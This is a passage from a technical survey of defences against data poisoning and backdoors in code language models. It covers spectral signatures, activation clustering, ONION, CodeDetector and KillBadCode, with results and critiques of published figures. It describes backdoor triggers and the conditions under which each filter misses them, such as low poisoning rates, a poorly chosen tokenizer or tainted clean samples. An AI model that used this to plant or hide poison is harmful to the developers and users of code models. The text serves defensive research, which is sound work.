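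The researchers took the relevant functions from the original poisoned files and inserted each into many different host files, so that the resulting files had little in common. They then fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, an open code model. The attack success rate (ASR), here the share of all completions that contained the insecure code, generally fell. It fell most for unsafe loading of data files, where it had been 41%, and faulty certificate checks, where it had been only 17%. For the other four attacks, the ASR had been between 57% and 68% with near duplicates, and was still between 46% and 64% without them.

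Removing near duplicates stops an attacker who copies the same poisoned file with few changes, but not one who varies the code around the poison. Rubel and colleagues suspect that their rebuilt files were modestly less effective because they combined functions that don't normally appear together. Natural-looking files might lose less of their effect, and a current language model could write them quickly.

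The varied files reused functions from the same 40 originals, so a defender who compared individual functions instead of whole files might still have found the copies, though the experiment did not test this. Comparing functions would take more computing time and produce more false matches, because honest programmers often copy functions. It would also fail against an attacker who wrote every function from scratch. Of the defences that Rubel and colleagues tried, only fine-pruning, a repair applied after training, worked well.

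### What governments recommend

Official advice largely matches this procedure. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the guide (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025).

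The guidance recommends recording changes to the data in a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but not remove them. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the new version. Before each training run, the company should verify the database's certificate, and stop the run and audit everything if the check fails. This gives good protection against tampering inside the company, but it requires managing signing keys and sometimes delays an expensive run. It also doesn't detect poisoned code that was already in the dataset when it was first signed.

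NSA also suggests asking dataset and model suppliers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. A supplier that has missed a hidden backdoor could still honestly sign such a statement. For data from the open web, NSA proposes trusting only what appears on many independent sites. For code, this would mean counting the sources of each file before removing duplicates, which is one reason to keep a list of removed copies. An attacker with enough accounts could still make copies of a file look independent, and original code that exists in only one place would be rejected.

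The guidance suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison, provided that there are few poisoned examples. This recommendation looks weaker now than it did in May 2025. Later that year, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, so extra clean data may not help much. The guidance is more cautious about filtering at web scale, saying that precise instructions are impractical for now. It advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use such data until there is a better way to establish trust.

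## Finding poisoned samples in a model's internal representations

Provenance checks and deduplication can miss poisoned files. A defender can look for them by training a model on the suspect data and examining how it encodes each sample. If the model has learned a backdoor, it often encodes samples containing the trigger differently from the rest, even if the code looks ordinary to a human reader. The defender then deletes the samples that stand out and trains a new model on the remaining ones.

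This encoding, called a representation, is a vector, or list of numbers, that a layer inside the model computes for each input. Two methods from 2018 search representations for poisoned samples. Spectral signatures looks for a direction along which poisoned samples are outliers, and activation clustering tries to separate them as a group. Both require training at least twice. This is easy for a company that fine-tunes a small defect detector, but a corpus owner would have to pretrain a model and then discard it.

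### How spectral signatures work

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced the method for image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Run each training sample x through the model and record its representation R(x).
3. Compute the average representation R̄ and subtract it from each R(x).
4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most. In linear algebra, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred representations.
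5. Give each sample the score s(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
6. Remove the samples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks are poisoned, and train a new model from scratch.

The score is the squared distance between a sample and the average, measured only along v. For a classifier, the defender does steps 3 to 5 separately for each label and removes the highest-scoring samples from each.

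Suppose a company has 10,000 functions, 500 of them poisoned, and it guesses the 5% poisoning rate correctly. It removes 1.5 × 500 = 750 functions. If the ranking is perfect, it removes all 500 poisoned functions and 250 clean ones. If the filter has 90% recall, it removes 450 poisoned functions and 300 clean ones. The remaining 9,250 functions then include 50 poisoned ones, a rate of about 0.5%, which can be enough to plant a backdoor. If the dataset had no poisoned functions, the method would still remove 750 clean ones.

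### Why a shared trigger stands out

The trigger always appears with the attacker's output, so training strengthens the model's internal signal for the trigger. This signal shifts the representations of all the poisoned samples in the same direction, while clean samples differ from each other in many directions.

Let ε be the poisoning rate and d the distance between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one. If both groups have the same natural variance along the line between these averages, the total variance along that line is

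natural variance + ε(1 − ε)d²

For example, suppose the natural variance along this line is 1 and d is 10. Functions also differ in length, which creates a variance of 3 in another direction. At a 5% poisoning rate, the variance along the trigger's line is 1 + 0.0475 × 100 = 5.75. This exceeds 3, so v points towards the poisoned samples and they get high scores. At 1%, the variance is only 1.99, so v points along the length direction instead, and the filter removes unusually long or short functions. At 0.025%, or 20 poisoned files in 80,000, the variance is 1.025, so the trigger has almost no effect on the overall variance.

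Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate nearly all poisoned samples from nearly all clean ones if d² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest natural variance in any direction. This guarantee requires a distance d of about 11σ at a poisoning rate ε of 5%, 24σ at 1% and 155σ at 0.025%. The method can also work at shorter distances, but the figures show why rarer poison is harder to find.

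In the image experiments, the researchers added pictures of cars, marked and labelled as cats, to a set of cat pictures. This raised the largest singular value (a measure of variation in the main direction) from 1,017 to 1,884, but the second largest only from 892 to 1,031. The filter usually removed nearly all the poisoned images. In one of its worst cases it missed 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a model trained on clean data.

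### Adapting the method to code

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found in 2020 that the image method did not work well on code without changes. Because their models predicted method names, there was no short list of labels to divide the samples by, and they scored the whole training set together. They also used several directions, v₁ to vₖ, and combined the projections:

s(x) = √( Σᵢ ((R(x) − R̄) · vᵢ)² )

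They reasoned that the image triggers were single pixels or small shapes, whereas a piece of dead code changes the structure of a function, so its effects may be spread over several directions. Recall was sometimes low with one direction and much higher with more, though it didn't rise steadily. They settled on k = 10.

It was also unclear which representation to use. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tested a recurrent network that reads code as a sequence of tokens, and code2seq, which reads paths through the syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program fit together. In both, an encoder turns the code into vectors and a decoder writes the function's name one word at a time. For each word, the decoder combines the most relevant of the encoder's vectors into a "context vector". They tried both the encoder's overall output and the context vectors. With the context vectors, they scored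 each function by its most suspicious one.

The table gives the share of poisoned samples that the filter removed when the attacker used a fixed target. The ASR after defence is in brackets.

| Model and representation | Fixed trigger, 1% poison | Grammar-generated, 1% | Fixed trigger, 5% | Grammar-generated, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, Java, encoder output | 99.6% (0%) | 3.9% (97.6%) | 100% (0%) | 99.9% (0%) |
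| Recurrent, Java, context vectors | 0% (99.9%) | 0% (98.0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Recurrent, Python, encoder output | 100% (0%) | 99.8% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Recurrent, Python, context vectors | 56.6% (98.7%) | 35.7% (93.5%) | 100% (0%) | 99.9% (0%) |
| code2seq, Java, encoder output | 0% (92.2%) | 0% (93.9%) | 17.6% (97.8%) | 6.0% (97.9%) |
| code2seq, Java, context vectors | 64.5% (88.6%) | 34.2% (92.8%) | 96.9% (2.2%) | 96.0% (31.6%) |

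At 5% poisoning, the filter worked very well on the recurrent network with either representation. On code2seq, it worked only with context vectors, probably because code2seq's encoder output is a plain average over all the paths, which dilutes the few that pass through the trigger. At 1%, the results ranged from complete success to complete failure. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure these success rates, so they can't tell which representation to trust.

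Even very high recall may not be enough to stop the attack. With code2seq at a 5% poisoning rate, the filter removed 96.9% of the samples with the fixed trigger, and the ASR after defence was 2.2%. It removed 96.0% of the samples with grammar-generated triggers, but the ASR was still 31.6%. The attacker had planted about 26,000 samples in each case, so roughly 800 survived with the fixed trigger and 1,000 with grammar-generated triggers. The difference in ASR may come from the number of survivors, the kind of trigger or chance in training, and two results are too few to tell which.

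The filter did little harm to the models' normal performance in most tests. The clearest drop was with varying targets in Python at 10% poisoning, where the filter discarded 15% of the data. The recurrent network's F1 score, which measures how well the predicted names match the real ones, was between 23.4 and 24.9 after filtering, compared with 26.7 for a model trained on clean data.

### Why counting tokens fails

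Looking for outliers in the code itself would take much less compute, because it would skip the first round of training. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tried this in two ways, but neither worked. The first used a "bag of tokens", which records how often each token appears in a function and ignores the order. The second averaged the input embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to individual tokens before it processes them together.

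At 5% poisoning, the filter with averaged embeddings caught 3.2% of the Java samples with a fixed trigger and 3.6% of those with grammar-generated triggers. Deleting 7.5% of the dataset at random would have caught about 7.5% of the poisoned samples. The filter did worse than chance because it mostly selected functions that were unusual for other reasons.

A dead-code trigger adds a few tokens to a function that may have a hundred. Tokens such as `if`, `random` and `print` are also common in clean code, so adding them moves a function's average very little compared with the ordinary differences between a sorting routine and a network client. In the formula above, d is small and the natural variance is large. The trigger stands out only in later layers, where the model has combined the tokens into a learned feature that predicts the attacker's target. Similarly, Tran and colleagues found that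 the method failed on the raw pixels of images.

### Results on pretrained code models

The networks in the 2020 study were small and trained from scratch. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on CodeBERT, a pretrained code model, using 300,000 Python functions. For code summarisation with 5% of the training data poisoned, the method caught about 95% of the samples with fixed or grammar-generated triggers when it removed exactly as many samples as the attacker had planted. It caught over 99% when it removed 1.5 times as many. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, it caught none of the samples with grammar-generated triggers, even when it removed the larger number.

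Yang and colleagues report that the ASR for these triggers fell from 100% to between 8% and 15%. But they also ran the filter on the test inputs and counted the attack as blocked whenever it flagged an input, so it is hard to tell whether retraining removed the backdoor. For method naming with a fixed trigger, the filter's detection rate was 87.24% and the ASR after defence was 12.76%, which add up to exactly 100%. The trigger therefore seems to have still worked on the retrained model every time an input got past the filter. That would not be surprising, since missing 12.76% of the poison would leave about 1,900 poisoned samples in the training set.

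Sun and colleagues tested spectral signatures and activation clustering at a 1% poisoning rate on defect detection, clone detection, code search and code repair. They call both methods "almost ineffective" because of their low recall. Together with the mixed 1% results from 2020, this suggests that neither method is dependable at the low rates a realistic attacker would use, at least with the usual settings.

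### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the similar observation that a model may give a clean sample and a poisoned one the same label for different reasons. A defect detector labels a sound function "non-defective" because of how its code works, but gives a flawed function with a trigger the same label because of the trigger. The model's activations should therefore differ between the two functions.

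The defender trains a model on the suspect data, records the activations of its last hidden layer for every training sample, and groups the samples by label. Raw activations have too many dimensions for the distances between them to be informative, so the defender first reduces them to fewer dimensions (ten in the original study). The k-means algorithm then splits each label's samples into two clusters, assigning each sample to the nearer of two centres. If one cluster is much smaller than the other, the defender suspects that it contains the poisoned samples.

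k-means always produces two clusters, even when every sample is clean. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues therefore proposed three ways to decide whether the smaller one is poisoned:

- Compare the sizes. Clean labels usually split fairly evenly, and at worst 70/30, while poisoned labels split roughly according to the poisoning rate.
- Compute a silhouette score, which measures how clearly the clusters separate. They suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, although some poisoned labels scored only 0.09 or 0.10.
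- Train a new model without the suspect cluster, then ask it to label that cluster. If it mostly disagrees with the given labels, the cluster is probably poisoned.

The last test was the most reliable in the experiments, but it requires training a new model for each suspect cluster. It also works only if the poisoned samples are mislabeled. In a clean-label attack, where the labels are correct, the new model would predict those labels and the cluster would pass.

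Activation clustering found poisoned samples with nearly 100% accuracy on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, but in these experiments at least 10% of the samples with the target label were poisoned. Smaller groups are harder to isolate because k-means minimizes the average squared distance between samples and their cluster's centre. Splitting off a group with share p at distance d from the rest reduces that average by p(1 − p)d², which has the same form as the trigger's contribution to the variance in the spectral method. A group that makes up 1% of the samples therefore has to be about five times as far from the rest as two equal halves would be from each other. Otherwise, k-means will split the clean code in half, perhaps into long and short functions.

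The method also depends on having labels. Clean samples with the same label have something in common, which makes poisoned samples with that label easier to spot. Code summarisation and code generation have no such labels, so Yang and colleagues had to cluster the whole dataset at once. With a fixed trigger and 5% poisoning in the summarisation task, the smaller cluster contained 45.58% of all the samples and none of the poisoned ones. Deleting that cluster would have removed almost half the training set and increased the proportion of poisoned samples in the rest.

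Both methods look for the effects of a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) found that neither could reliably isolate triggerless poisoning.

### Searching for better settings

Most later studies of spectral signatures in code copied their settings from earlier work. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, asked whether those settings had made the method look worse than it is. They varied three things:

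- the number of singular vectors: 1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 or 50
- the model that supplied the representations: CodeBERT or CodeT5, another pretrained code model
- the share of the dataset removed: 10% or 15%

The study tested each of the resulting 28 combinations against fixed, grammar-generated and adaptive triggers at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. These 252 settings took 1,260 hours on Nvidia A100 processors. The task was to summarise Python functions, and the attacker's target was a fixed sentence claiming that the function loads from the disk safely. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even at 1% poisoning.

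By the "usual setting", Le and colleagues mean ten singular vectors and a removal of 1.5 times the poisoning rate. The ASR after defence for the two kinds of dead-code trigger was as follows:

| Trigger and poisoning rate | Usual setting | Best setting found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed, 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed, 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammar-generated, 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammar-generated, 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
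| Grammar-generated, 10% | 100% | 99.02% |

They conclude that the usual setting was suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, and that the best one lowered the ASR by an average of 41.67 percentage points in those six. The drop varied widely. For grammar-generated triggers, it was 95.71 points at 5% but less than one point at 10%. In one of the six, an adaptive-trigger scenario, both settings gave an ASR of 0%.

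The method can do better than its results at the usual setting suggest, but a defender couldn't count on matching its results at the best settings. Le and colleagues found those settings by retraining the model for each combination and testing it with the attacker's real trigger, which a defender doesn't have. The 4.29% is therefore what the method can achieve when the person picking the settings already knows the trigger. Even then, a 42.11% ASR for a fixed trigger at 10% poisoning would be a poor result for a company that relied on the filter.

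### How many singular vectors to use

The most useful finding for a defender concerns the number of singular vectors. These are the average ASRs after defence across all three kinds of trigger:

| Singular vectors | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 97.80% | 75.86% | 90.14% |
| 10, 15, 20 or 50 | 10.80% | 82.23% | 91.65% |

Le and colleagues recommend using many vectors when the poisoning rate is low and few when it is high. The evidence for using many at low rates is strong, since they did better by 87 points at 1% poisoning. The evidence for using few at high rates is much weaker. At 5% and 10% poisoning, small numbers of vectors did better by only about 6 and 2 points on average, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

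The variance formula may explain this pattern. Rare poison adds little variance, so the trigger's direction ranks behind several natural ones, such as length or topic, and the filter must use many directions to include it. When poison is common, its direction ranks near the top, and using more directions mostly scores samples on harmless peculiarities.

Representations from CodeBERT worked better than those from CodeT5 against fixed and grammar-generated triggers, although the average ASR was above 86% with either model. Removing 15% of the samples instead of 10% lowered the average ASR from 78.44% to 67.29%. After filtering, the summaries' BLEU scores, which measure how closely generated text matches a reference on a 100-point scale, generally stayed within a point of the original.

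The good results at 1% poisoning may be due in large part to the number of samples removed. When only 1% of the samples are poisoned, discarding 10% or 15% removes 10 or 15 times as many as the attacker planted, instead of the usual 1.5 times. This could partly explain why Le and colleagues did so much better at this rate than Sun and colleagues, although the models and tasks also differed.

Le and colleagues then tried a newer model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, at 1% poisoning. With 50 singular vectors instead of ten, the ASR after defence fell from 100% to 50% for grammar-generated triggers and from 25% to 12.5% for adaptive ones, but stayed at 100% for fixed triggers. All these figures are multiples of 12.5%, so they could come from as few as eight triggered functions, and the drop from 100% to 50% could be a difference of only four. The experiment does show that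 a defender can apply the method to a decoder-only model, the type behind most current coding assistants. Improta had thought it applied only to models with both an encoder and a decoder. But fixed triggers should be the easiest kind to find, so the method's failure to stop them is a bad sign for larger models.

### When the poisoning rate is unknown

A defender has to guess the poisoning rate to decide how many samples to remove and how many singular vectors to use. In the example with 500 poisoned functions among 10,000, a company that guessed 1% would remove 150 functions and leave at least 350 poisoned ones, however good the ranking. If it guessed 20%, it would remove 3,000 functions, at least 2,500 of them clean. Comparing cluster sizes in activation clustering requires a similar guess, because the defender has to decide how small a cluster must be to count as suspicious.

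Le and colleagues suggest estimating the poisoning rate from the model's test score. If the test data come from the same poisoned source as the training data, a backdoored model raises its score by repeating the attacker's sentence wherever the trigger appears. In their experiments, the clean model had a BLEU score of 17.69. Models scored about 26 at 10% poisoning, while at 1% they scored 19.50 with a fixed trigger and 17.40 with grammar-generated triggers. A score far above the published benchmark would therefore suggest heavy poisoning.

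This test is of limited use. A defender learns nothing from it if the test data are clean or if nobody has published a comparable score. At a poisoning rate of 10% with a fixed target, one training function in ten would have the same summary, so a defender could find the poisoning by counting repeated summaries, without any training. The test does not detect poisoning at low rates, and Le and colleagues advise defenders who see no unusual score to assume a low rate and choose settings to match.

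That is a sensible default, because a realistic attacker is more likely to plant a few dozen samples than thousands. A defender with plenty of data can use many singular vectors and remove far more than 1.5 times the suspected poison. For the company with 80,000 files, 20 of them poisoned, the usual 1.5 times rule would remove only 30 files, so it would need an almost perfect ranking to catch all the poison. Removing 5% would discard 4,000 files, but the ranking could be much less accurate. The discarded files would be the ones with the most unusual representations, so the company should check that the retrained model still handles rare kinds of code. Nobody seems to have shown that this works at a poisoning rate of 0.025%, a fortieth of the lowest rate that Le and colleagues tested.

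A newer method, *GradSentry*, avoids the guess by scoring each sample separately. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compute each sample's gradient, which describes how the model's output layer would have to change to fit that sample better. They found that these changes tend to be spread more evenly over many directions for poisoned samples. Their filter looks for two peaks in the distribution of all the samples' scores and removes every sample that scores above the valley between them.

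In tests with Llama-2-7B, an open language model, and 10% of the training samples poisoned, the filter reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Scoring took 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample, so 80,000 files would take about an hour at most. The filter also flagged many clean samples. In one typical test, it caught every poisoned sample, but about 44% of the samples it flagged were clean.

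Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on question answering, not code, and only against attacks that add a malicious link to the answer. They report that it works at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. Twenty files among 80,000 would probably be too few to form a visible peak, so the filter would fall back on a default threshold that the researchers chose using question-answering data. A company would have to set its own threshold for code, for example by planting a few harmless triggers in a copy of its dataset and checking whether the filter finds them.

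## Finding trigger tokens by how unusual they make the code

Filters that search a model's representations need a model trained on the suspect data. Examining the code itself takes less computation. Counting tokens failed because dead-code triggers use common tokens such as `if` and `print`, but these tokens can still appear in unusual places. The filters in this group measure how well each token fits the tokens around it and look for tokens whose removal makes the code more predictable.

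### How predictable code is

*On the Naturalness of Software* measures how repetitive human-written code is using n-gram models. These models predict each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, based on how often each sequence appeared in the training text. For instance, if `=` often followed `for (i` in the training text, a 4-gram model gives `=` a high probability after those tokens.

The standard measure of predictability is cross-entropy. For a piece of code s with N tokens t₁ to t_N, a 4-gram model's cross-entropy is

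H(s) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ P(tᵢ | tᵢ₋₃, tᵢ₋₂, tᵢ₋₁)

This is the average number of bits of surprise per token. Perplexity is 2 to the power of H. A cross-entropy of 2 bits is like choosing among 4 equally likely tokens at each step, and 8 bits is like choosing among 256.

English text stayed near 8 bits in the experiments, while some of the ten Java projects fell below 2. Using sequences longer than 3- or 4-grams helped little. Models also predicted the project they were trained on better than any of the other nine, because each project has its own names and conventions. This is a problem for a trigger filter, since a harmless name from an unfamiliar project can look as unusual as a trigger.

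### Deleting one token

Take the line `r_rb = x * x` from the earlier example, where `_rb` is the trigger. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a 2-gram model, which looks only at the previous token, gives these made-up scores in bits:

| Token | Full line | Without `_rb` | Without `*` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `r` | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `_rb` | 10 | – | 10 |
| `=` | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| `x` | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `*` | 2 | 2 | – |
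| `x` | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 25 | 12 | 28 |
| Average per token | 4.17 | 2.40 | 5.60 |

The trigger `_rb` contributes 10 bits because its probability after `r` is only 1/1024. It also makes the next token harder to predict, since the model has no training examples of what follows `_rb`. Deleting the trigger lowers the cross-entropy by 1.77 bits, whereas deleting `*` raises it by 1.43 bits because two variables in a row are rare. A token is therefore suspicious if deleting it lowers the cross-entropy.

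Dead code seems to make a function more predictable if it was there originally and less predictable if an attacker inserted it. Sun and colleagues found this pattern on average when they scored 20 clean functions containing dead code and 20 poisoned ones, each with and without the dead lines. The difference presumably arises because programmers write dead code to suit the function around it. The sample was small, though.

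### ONION in English and in code

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used deletion to find triggers in English text. ONION removes each word in turn and gives it the suspicion score

f = p₀ − p

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full text and p is the perplexity without that word. Words that score above a threshold are suspected triggers. In "I really love cf this 3D movie", the odd word out is "cf".

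ONION is mainly meant to clean live inputs to a finished model, where mistakes matter less. In a test on film reviews with rare words as triggers, it removed 76% of the trigger words, but 44% of the words it removed from poisoned reviews were ordinary ones. It also removed at least one word from 29% of clean reviews. This rarely mattered, because a review usually keeps its meaning without one word. When a defender filters training data, however, each false alarm can mean discarding a whole sample.

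False alarms are a worse problem in code because functions are long. If each ordinary token has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a 20-word sentence has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, and a 200-token function has an 87% chance. Project-specific names raise the chance further.

ONION can also miss the trigger itself. Sun and colleagues scored every token in a C function whose trigger was a dead `if` statement. Ordinary tokens such as `static` scored above zero, while all the trigger's tokens scored below zero. Deleting one token probably breaks the rest of the statement, which makes the code even harder to predict.

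In their full test on defect detection, ONION flagged 69% of clean functions and only 25% of poisoned ones. The test may be a little unfair to ONION, because they set the threshold to zero, whereas Qi and colleagues tuned it. But *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (2022) reports hardly better results with a tuned threshold. For renamed identifiers, altered constants and dead code, about 2% of the samples ONION flagged were poisoned. The datasets were 2% poisoned, so flagging samples at random would have done as well.

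### CodeDetector and triggers with many tokens

The same paper introduced CodeDetector, a filter that looks for tokens that damage a model's performance. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Use integrated gradients to find the words that most influence its predictions. This technique changes a blank input gradually into the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way.
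3. Insert each influential word into every test sample and measure the model's performance again.
4. If performance falls from p to p′ and (p − p′)/p is at least 0.3, treat the word as a trigger and remove every training sample that contains it.

This makes sense for a single-word trigger, because inserting the word would activate the backdoor throughout the test set and the score would collapse. But a trigger can consist of many tokens that do nothing separately. Sun and colleagues showed this with a clone detector backdoored by a dead `if` statement containing a sine. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98.22% on clean code and 0 when they inserted the whole trigger. Inserting the most harmful single token lowered it by about 0.01, far below the threshold of 0.3. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 wouldn't help much, since differences that small could be chance.

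The published results for CodeDetector conflict. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* reports 100% recall on dead-code triggers, with 73.5% of the flagged samples poisoned. *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports recall between 0% and 3.33% in every setting.

Part of the gap may come from the triggers. The dead code in the 2022 experiments included declarations of oddly named variables, and such a name could activate the backdoor by itself. This can't explain why CodeDetector also failed in the later tests on a single fixed suffix, which is the kind of trigger it should catch. CodeDetector's code was not public, so the later team rebuilt it from the description and got no reply when they asked its creators for help. The rebuilt version may be faulty, so the sine experiment is better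 evidence of a real weakness than the near-zero recall.

### How KillBadCode works

Sun and colleagues presented their own filter, KillBadCode, at the software-engineering conference ICSE in 2025, and Yuan and colleagues extended it as DetBadCode for the journal *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*. KillBadCode deletes tokens one at a time, as ONION does, but judges each token by its effect across the whole dataset. The original version works as follows:

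1. Collect about 2,000 clean functions in the same programming language as the suspect data. They need no labels.
2. Train a 4-gram model on them.
3. For each suspect function s, compute the cross-entropy H(s), then delete one token at a time and compute it again.
4. Whenever deleting a token lowers the cross-entropy, record the gain. Ignore deletions that raise it.
5. Add up the gains for identical tokens across the dataset.
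6. Treat the ten tokens with the largest totals as triggers, and remove every sample that contains any of them.

For example, suppose `hex` is a harmless but rare token. Deleting it gains 0.5 bits in each of 20 functions, for a total of 10 bits. Deleting the trigger `rb` gains only 0.2 bits in each of 219 poisoned functions, but the total is about 44 bits. ONION would score `hex` as more suspicious in any one function, whereas KillBadCode ranks `rb` first.

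Deleting the trigger tokens but keeping the samples would leave the attacker's false labels in place. In a defect-detection dataset, the model would still learn from flawed functions labeled "non-defective."

A larger language model does worse than the 4-gram model. These are the results for one fixed suffix in defect detection:

| Language model | Recall | False positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
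| 4-gram | 100% | 3.81% | 20 minutes |
| CodeBERT | 59.87% | 65.24% | 6 h 33 min |
| Code Llama | 100% | 92.87% | 21 h 18 min |

Sun and colleagues explain that the larger models use the whole function as context, so one strange token hardly affects their predictions. The 4-gram model uses only the three previous tokens, so a sequence absent from its training data affects its predictions strongly.

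The filter's recall depends heavily on its tokenizer, the program that splits code into tokens. In defect detection, average recall was 100% with Code Llama's tokenizer but 8.37% with CodeBERT's, apparently because CodeBERT's cuts code into larger pieces that can hide a suffix. A company that switches tokenizers could lose nearly all its protection without seeing an error message.

### Results in 20 tests

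Sun and colleagues used the same four tasks and 1% poisoning rate as in their tests of spectral signatures and activation clustering. They tried three published attacks, two of them in two variants, making five kinds of trigger and 20 scenarios. KillBadCode's recall was 100% in all of them. Its false positive rates varied much more:

| Trigger | Defect detection | Clone detection | Code search | Code repair |
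|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed suffix | 3.81% | 2.50% | 1.11% | 0.53% |
| Suffixes from a set of five | 5.18% | 11.98% | 1.38% | 1.44% |
| Fixed dead code | 3.03% | 2.86% | 3.10% | 1.53% |
| Grammar-generated dead code | 14.88% | 12.39% | 4.69% | 2.67% |
| Renamed identifier | 23.43% | 15.58% | 20.31% | 3.77% |

Sun and colleagues report an average false positive rate of 8.30%, but these 20 values average about 6.8%. Renamed identifiers cause the most false positives, probably because the tokenizer splits a name such as `ret_val_` into pieces that are common in clean code.

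The paper's precision figures are misleading. It reports that 96.42% of the samples flagged for the fixed suffix in defect detection were poisoned. With 1% poisoning, about 219 of the 21,854 training functions were poisoned, and at a false positive rate of 3.81% the filter flagged about 824 clean ones. Even if it caught every poisoned function, its precision would be 219/1,043, or 21%. The published 96.42% fits a test with roughly equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples, which no realistic dataset would have. Losing 824 clean functions is still tolerable for a fine-tuner, although a false positive rate of 8% would discard a lot of clean code from a large corpus.

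Speed is a clear advantage. Training the 4-gram model took between 1 and 14 seconds, and the whole process took from 5 minutes for code repair to 43 minutes for code search. Spectral signatures and activation clustering needed over 24 hours for code repair, nearly all of it spent training the poisoned model that these methods require.

Retraining on the filtered data removed most of the backdoors' effect. In defect detection, the average ASR fell to 33.53%, close to the clean model's rate of about 31%, and accuracy barely changed. StarCoder-1B, a larger code model, also ended up close to its clean version, at 57.36% against 57.79%. In clone detection, the ASR after defence was 4.00%, compared with 1.61% for a clean model.

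One result doesn't fit the perfect recall. In code repair with mixed suffixes, the retrained model still produced the attacker's fixed program for 15.18% of triggered inputs. A clean model never did, so some poisoned samples probably remained in the retraining data.

### Reducing the false alarms

The extended version adds two checks between finding the ten tokens and removing samples. The first looks at how each token spreads across the labels. If an attacker relabels triggered functions as non-defective, the trigger will appear far more often under that label than under "defective". For each token t, the check computes

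log(P(t | non-defective) / P(t | defective))

It combines this ratio with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and keeps a token as a suspected trigger only if its bias is at least three standard deviations from the norm. It does not flag a rare but harmless name that appears equally often under both labels.

The second check is a form of static program analysis that tests, for each sample separately, whether the suspicious token can be removed without breaking the code or changing its meaning. A compiler tests whether the shortened code is still valid, and CodeBERT compares the meanings of the old and new names. For example, `get_credential_rb` means the same without its suffix, but `rb` can't be removed from a C function where it is the whole name of a ring buffer. If none of the suspicious tokens in a sample can be removed, the filter keeps the sample.

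Yuan and colleagues tested the checks on the three kinds of trigger that had caused the most trouble. These are the false positive rates in clone detection:

| Checks added | Mixed suffixes | Grammar-generated dead code | Renamed identifier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.98% | 12.39% | 15.58% | 13.32% |
| Static analysis only | 11.98% | 11.07% | 14.53% | 12.53% |
| Label check only | 3.27% | 5.82% | 12.34% | 7.14% |
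| Both | 3.27% | 4.52% | 11.34% | 6.37% |

The label check accounted for most of the drop in false positives. Recall stayed at 100%, and the run time rose from 21 to 27 minutes. In defect detection, the two checks cut false positives from 14.88% to 2.04% for grammar-generated dead code, but only from 23.43% to 14.41% for renamed identifiers.

The gains were smaller in code search and code repair, which have no pair of labels like "defective" and "non-defective". The average over the same three triggers fell from 8.79% to 6.46% in code search and from 2.63% to 1.97% in code repair. A company that trains a code generator on plain source files shouldn't expect much from the label check, since its files have no labels.

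The static check could also let poisoned samples through. It relies on hand-written rules about what counts as removable, and Yuan and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the rules could design a trigger to satisfy them. A defender who can tolerate losing more samples might reasonably omit this check, because it lowered the average by less than one point in clone detection once the label check was in place.

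### What the filter assumes

KillBadCode depends on its sample of clean code being free of the trigger. When 0.5% of that sample contained the trigger, recall in code repair fell from 100% to 0.11%. In a sample of 2,000 functions, 0.5% is only ten. The 4-gram model learns those ten examples, so the trigger no longer looks unusual and the filter fails without warning.

The clean code doesn't have to come from the same source as the suspect data. In clone detection, taking the clean code from a different Java collection raised the false positive rate only from 2.50% to 3.81%, and recall stayed at 100%. Yuan and colleagues recommend using well-known benchmark datasets, or splitting the clean sample into parts, training a model on each and checking that the models all flag similar tokens. Splitting the sample helps only if some of the parts are clean. Code archived before code models became a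 target would be safer, though newer language features would look suspicious.

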